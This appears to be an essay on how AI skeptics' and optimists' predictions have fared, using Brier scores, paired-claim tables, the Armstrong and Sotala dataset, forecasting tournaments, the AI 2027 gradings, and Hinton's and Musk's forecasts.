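In 2018 Brooks predicted that no AI system before 2030 would have an "ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse, meaning one in which each day is not a repeat of the last. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly complained that LLMs do not get better at a job over time as an employee does. He compared working with one to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written notes.

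The comparison fits because developers normally fix a model's weights before releasing it. A model can still learn a lot within a single session. The strongest evidence against the skeptics is that GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, often in fewer moves than people needed. But when the session ends, the model keeps only what the software around it has saved as notes. Memo's weights also stayed fixed throughout the July trials, and its model had no extra training for the homes it entered in the autumn. Sunday can teach the model a new way of folding with one demonstration, but engineers do this by retraining a copy.

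Short memory also limits robots within a single job. Canberk, a researcher at Sunday, told the television station WFTV that many robot models work well over short periods but have too little effective memory for household work that takes them from room to room.

Developers can't simply leave the training switched on, because a network stores everything it knows in the same weights. Adjusting them to fit a new fact can damage old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Several groups have made progress on this problem:

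- In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, which it could no longer see, rose from about 33% to 47%. But its grasp of earlier passages declined as it studied more.
- In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on older questions. After ordinary training its score fell by 89%. When they changed only the small parts of its memory most specific to the new facts, it fell by 11%.
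- In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld and colleagues used a model that had seen a demonstration to teach the same model without it. The model learned several skills one after another and kept the earlier ones.

These are short experiments in which researchers chose the lessons, whereas an employee learns for years, mostly without anyone choosing them. A fair test would put two copies of one system to work in different offices for six months, with no engineers retraining them. The general complaint would no longer hold if each copy then did much better in its own office than a new copy did, and had lost none of its old skills. Brooks's version is harder to test because he did not say how to measure the level of a mouse.

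### Language models as a route to human-level AI

LeCun has said since at least 2023 that LLMs are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. His claim applies only to LLMs, and he expects machines to get there in some other way. Apart from the argument about errors, his main reasons concern data and planning.

LeCun supports his point about data with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes alone. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text provides too little information for learning how the world works. But bytes are a poor measure of how much can be learned from them. Most of what the eye sees in one second repeats what it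 saw in the last, while people write things down because someone might want to know them. Children born blind also grow up to be intelligent without any of that visual data.

LeCun argues that predicting words is the wrong way to learn the world model that he thinks an AI needs to plan safe actions. In 2025 his group at Meta trained a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how to pick up and put down objects in laboratories that were new to it. These tasks are much simpler than folding a shirt, so the result shows that learning from video can work, but not that it works better than predicting words.

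His opponents reply that developers have gone far beyond predicting text. They train models by reinforcement learning to solve problems, and connect them to search engines, programming tools and proof checkers. LLM technology has also spread to robots. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google DeepMind all build robot models on networks first trained on images and text. But they also report that 1X derives a robot's actions from a model that generates video. This approach is closer to what LeCun recommends.

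The reply is strong, but it makes the dispute harder to settle. If "LLM" means a network that only predicts text, LeCun may well be right, but his claim no longer covers the systems that companies sell. If it means anything that contains such a network, he could be proved wrong because of a component that hardly matters. The two sides would have to agree on a definition now, and a reasonable one would be based on where most of a system's abilities come from. By that test, LeCun would be wrong if developers reached human-level AI by starting with a network trained mainly on text and adding tools, images and reinforcement learning. He would be right if the system learned mainly from video and action, with language added on. Until either happens, the best evidence for him would be a long stall in LLM-based systems while another approach kept improving.

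### Consciousness and "real" understanding

Claims that machines will never be conscious, or never really understand anything, also stand, but only because nobody knows how to refute them. The philosopher John Searle gave the classic argument in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but uses a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols to write answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle held that the man understands nothing he writes, and that a computer running a program is in the same position. Because the argument already assumes perfect answers, a chatbot can't refute it by answering well.

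Some researchers instead examine how AI systems work internally. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed 14 features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a system that makes information available to many processes at once. They judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. They assumed that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which Searle denied. The theories are unsettled even for people. A study of 256 volunteers, published in *Nature* in 2025, tested two leading theories and found results that conflicted with both.

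Several critics have turned such claims into forecasts by naming things they said a machine without understanding could not do. Machines have since done some of those things.

### Claims that have survived an attempt

Some of these predictions stand mainly because their deadlines have not passed. The prediction that no machine will live like a mouse before 2030, for example, cannot be confirmed until then. LeCun's claim has no deadline, but it is also unsettled. Companies are spending enormous sums on LLM-based systems that could prove him wrong, and those systems are still improving.

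The prediction about personal care still stands because few people have tried to overturn it. Brooks says that in 2018 he expected governments to pay for the basic research, and they did not. The prediction's survival is therefore weak evidence about how hard the task is.

The doubt about robot hands has held up best. Engineers have been trying to make robots handle objects since 1961, when Heinrich Ernst had a computer-controlled arm stack blocks at MIT. They have built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks says that none has proved strong and durable enough for industrial work, where the two-fingered gripper of the 1960s is still standard. The doubts about reliability and continual learning come next, because well-funded laboratories have worked hard on both and improved them without closing the gap. The doubt about household robots ranks lower because the robots have had serious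 trials in strangers' homes only since this autumn, and they have already proved it wrong about laundry.

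## How the errors of skeptics and optimists compare

The doubt about robot hands has held up for decades, while LeCun's claim about the table was proved wrong within a year. Optimists' forecasts have varied just as much in how well they held up. It is hard to say which side has been more accurate, partly because skeptics and optimists usually make different kinds of claims.

Events can refute a prediction of "never" but can't confirm it. A skeptic who says "not before 2030" can name a later year when 2030 comes, while an optimist's "by 2030" fails on a known date, even if the machine arrives in 2031. Memory also distorts the record. People still quote Simon's promise of a chess champion within ten years, but hardly anyone remembers the people who correctly doubted it.

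### Scoring a probability

Forecasters who state probabilities are easier to compare. The usual measure is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1.

Suppose a skeptic gives a 2% chance that a machine will do some task within ten years, and an optimist gives 90%. Each gives the same odds as before that a machine will do it within fifty years. No machine does the task within ten years, but one does within fifty. The table adds two other people for comparison.

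| Forecaster | Ten-year claim (fails) | Fifty-year claim (comes true) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic: 2% on both | 0.0004 | 0.9604 | 0.48 |
| Optimist: 90% on both | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Someone who says 50% to everything | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Someone who says 2%, then 90% | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The skeptic and the optimist both do worse than someone who admits to knowing nothing. Each was right once, but each gave the same odds for a fifty-year period as for a ten-year one.

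The choice of questions affects the scores as much as the formula does. Suppose that at the start of each decade, the same two people give the odds that the machine will arrive during that decade, and it arrives in the fifth. The skeptic's average score is now 0.19 and the optimist's is 0.65, so the skeptic does much better despite being wrong about the decade in which the machine arrived.

### Twelve pairs of claims

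Most of the critics and enthusiasts in this history gave no probabilities, so the next table compares them more crudely, by pairing an optimist with a skeptic on each of twelve tasks. The only claim not already discussed is from Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, who said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years.

The last three columns show which side was nearer the truth 10, 25 and 50 years after the skeptic's claim. The skeptic counts as nearer until a machine has done the task, and the optimist does from then on. If a machine has already done the task, the entries for future dates are certain too.

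| Task | Optimist | Skeptic | Year a machine did it | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a sonnet | Turing, 1949: eventually | Jefferson, 1949, as Turing read him | 2022 | Skeptic | Skeptic | Skeptic |
| Beat the world chess champion | Simon and Newell, 1957: by 1967 | Dreyfus, 1965 | 1997 | Skeptic | Skeptic | Optimist |
| Prove an important new theorem | Simon and Newell, 1957: by 1967 | Dreyfus, 1965 | 1996 | Skeptic | Skeptic | Optimist |
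| Compose music that listeners value | Simon and Newell, 1957: by 1967 | Hofstadter, 1979 | 1997 | Skeptic | Optimist | Optimist |
| Translate as well as a professional | Researchers of the 1950s: soon | Bar-Hillel, 1962 | 2024 | Skeptic | Skeptic | Skeptic |
| Type out ordinary speech | Samuel, 1973: no date | Pierce, 1969 | 2017 | Skeptic | Skeptic | Optimist |
| Play table tennis at a high level | Papert, 1968: no date | Dreyfus, 1967 | 2025 | Skeptic | Skeptic | Skeptic |
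| Pass for a person in conversation | Turing, 1950: about 2000 | Penrose, 1996 | 2025 | Skeptic | Skeptic | Optimist |
| Drive in city traffic | Brin, 2012: by 2017 | Levy and Murnane, 2004 | 2020 | Skeptic | Optimist | Optimist |
| Solve Winograd schemas | Hovy, 2011: no date | Levesque, 2010 | 2019 | Optimist | Optimist | Optimist |
| Teach itself common sense from hand-written rules | Lenat, 1984: no date | Dreyfus, 1992 | Not yet | Skeptic | Skeptic | Open |
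| Surpass human intelligence as a whole | Vinge, 1993: by 2023 | Hofstadter, 2008 | Not yet, by most accounts | Skeptic | Open | Open |

After ten years, the skeptics were closer to the truth in eleven of the twelve cases, and after 25 years in eight. After 50 years, the optimists were closer in seven cases and the skeptics in three. Machines have now done ten of the twelve things the optimists predicted, but all six of the dates the optimists gave were too early.

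Part of this pattern comes from the scoring rule, under which the lead can only pass from the skeptic to the optimist, but the table does show how long that took. Some of the years are also debatable. The theorem of 1996 was the Robbins conjecture, and a reader who thinks it too minor could wait for the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, in which case Dreyfus was still nearer after 50 years.

These disputes are weak evidence that skeptics' claims now fail faster. The six claims from before 1970 lasted between 31 and 73 years, while the four later ones that have failed lasted between 9 and 29. But the later figures leave out claims that are still standing, and a claim made in 2010 that has already failed can't have lasted more than 16 years. Twelve well-known disputes are also a poor sample of everything people predicted.

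### How late was Simon?

Dividing the time an event took by the time the forecaster allowed gives a ratio that can be compared across forecasts of different lengths. Simon and Newell allowed ten years for a chess champion and it took 40, so their ratio is 4. It is also 4 for music, if the audience in Oregon can stand in for the critics they had in mind. For the theorem, it is 3.9 using the Robbins conjecture and 6.9 using the Riemann hypothesis. Their fourth forecast, about the form that psychological theories would take, is worded too loosely to be assigned a date.

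Other optimists came closer. Turing allowed about 50 years for his conversation test and it took 75, a ratio of 1.5. Brin's ratio is 1.6. In about 1990, Furui allowed another 20 years for machines to match people at recognising speech, and they did so on telephone calls after about 27, a ratio of 1.35.

The ratio can't be calculated for a skeptic who says "never". For a dated skeptical forecast, the ratio is below 1 when the event comes early. Brooks's date of 2032 for a driverless taxi service allowed 14 years, and Waymo took about six. If the date counts as an estimate, his ratio is about 0.4, and his error was proportionally larger than Turing's or Brin's.

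### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

The best-known systematic study, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year the forecaster gave with a 50% chance.

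There was reason to expect predictions of human-level AI to be poor. People tend to judge well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI faces the problem once and may not live to learn whether the prediction was right.

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about forecasts of when AI will arrive. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of it, so they rejected the theory. The second is that people always predict AI is about 20 years away. They found some support for this, since 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future. The 15 predictions whose dates had already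 passed looked much the same. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public dataset had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction. In that column, "expert authority" could mean either an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. As a result, Brooks and Kurzweil were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that the error was found because he and Armstrong had published their data.

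Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The people trying to build human-level AI were the most optimistic group. They may know more, or people who expect success soon may be more likely to choose that work. These figures can't show which, and Armstrong himself called the data incredibly sparse. AI Impacts later cleaned the dataset and kept 65 of the 95 predictions, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The median date stayed at 2030.

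The way predictions get into such a collection is a more serious problem for the history of optimism. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed 63 computer scientists. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that they were apparently more pessimistic than the six people in the dataset who had made public statements in the same early period. So the field as a whole was probably less optimistic than its famous quotations suggest. The collection also omits skeptics who said "never", because they gave no date to record.

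### A tournament that began in 2022

Better evidence has come since 2022 from people who gave probabilities on precise questions before the answers were known. That year the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI, climate and biology. The others were superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests.

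By 2025 the institute could grade 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
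| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, the forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the forecast of 8.6% has a score of 0.84. Lower scores are better, and both groups would have scored 0.25 with a forecast of 50%.

These forecasters weren't cautious about technology in general. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines did, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the superforecasters' larger mistakes about AI don't show that they were worse forecasters.

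Individual participants failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Those who did well on the short-term questions did not share any particular view of the dangers AI might pose by 2100, so a good record over three years is weak evidence of who is right about the distant future. The next large group of questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

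### Optimists who were too cautious

Most of the tournament's participants were not enthusiastic about AI, but a survey that opened in late 2024 attracted people who were. Half of its 421 respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

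| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

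The respondents overestimated progress on software, but their largest error about AI was underestimating revenue. One respondent noted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this reversed the usual complaint that enthusiasts see high test scores and overrate AI's effect on the economy. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them sooner.

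### The gradings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the most detailed optimistic forecast of recent years. In its scenario, AI systems take over programming and then AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The team later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. It is therefore unfair to grade the scenario as a firm promise, though readers could easily take the title that way.

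In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the first year of its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than predicted.

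The 65% figure comes from averaging by category. Averaging all the individual predictions instead would have given 75% or more. The graph published with the scenario contained an error and did not match the model behind it, so progress on the length of programming tasks that AI can complete was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on which of the two is used. In August the AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%.

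In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds much more sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had just published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on unusual access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, probably mostly because its own AI was helping. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was now speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect. All of them now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

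Skeptics have reasons not to concede yet. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their staff's use of AI to calculate that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He also calculates that the original scenario overestimated such task lengths more than a hundredfold. Redwood Research had earlier put the gap between METR's tests and ordinary work inside AI companies at only a factor of two or three.

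Naam and METR could both be right, because they measured different things. An assistant that needs checking every 15 minutes may still greatly speed up a company's research. But the scenario requires AI that can work alone for months, and Naam's evidence is more relevant to that requirement.

The grade has changed twice in a year because *AI 2027* is mostly still about the future. A related forecast, Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, will be easier to settle. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines the term more precisely and puts the chance at about 6%. The 6% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.004 if powerful AI does not arrive by then and 0.88 if it does.

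### Radiologists and robotaxis

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose network had transformed image recognition four years earlier, said people should stop training radiologists. He expected deep learning to outperform radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten.

Hinton's forecast about ability has partly held up. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than standard screening and cut the number of readings by 44%. But radiologists still took part in the AI-supported screening, and their job also includes comparing scans with a patient's history, advising other doctors and carrying out procedures. Hinton's advice about training was wrong. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been speaking only about reading images,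 and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Elon Musk has made similar mistakes more often. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. No owner reported a coast-to-coast trip without taking over until the end of 2025, and that driver had to watch the road throughout. Musk also promised a million robotaxis for 2020, but Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers in June 2025, in Austin, with an employee in the front seat. The next month he said the service would probably reach half the American population by the end of the year, but it did not.

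Musk runs the company that sells the cars, so the dates he predicts may be partly advertising. Hinton had nothing to sell to radiologists, so his error is better evidence of how a well-informed optimist goes wrong.

### Why each side goes wrong

Skeptics usually looked at the best method of their day, correctly saw why it would fail, and assumed that all machines would share its limits. Bar-Hillel did this with dictionaries, Dreyfus with search, and Levy and Murnane with hand-written rules. Optimists looked at a successful demonstration and assumed that most of the work was done. Simon had a program that proved theorems from a textbook, Hinton had a network that labelled photographs, and Musk had a car that could stay in its lane. They underestimated rare cases, such as a dead traffic light, and the parts of a job that the demonstration left out.

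In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished two kinds of goals, which helps to explain both errors. Some goals need only "grind", meaning more work and money, and people can predict grind fairly well. Others, such as the Riemann hypothesis, need an insight that nobody has had yet, and its date is almost impossible to predict. Optimists tend to treat a goal as grind when it still needs an insight, as Simon did with chess and translation researchers did in the 1950s. Skeptics see that an insight is missing but overlook that someone may have it soon.

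Recent forecasts have also been too low because forecasters judged how hard a task looked instead of extending past trends. Trends have been the better guide over the past decade, when much of the progress came from steadily enlarging networks and adding computing power. Epoch AI suggests that this mistake partly explains why forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench.

Even careful forecasters make this mistake. Redwood Research describes an error by a member of its staff, who had expected AI to handle programming tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests when the results were cheap and easy to check. The real figure was about 20 times. He had correctly distinguished work a machine can check for itself from work it can't, but badly underestimated how much the difference mattered.
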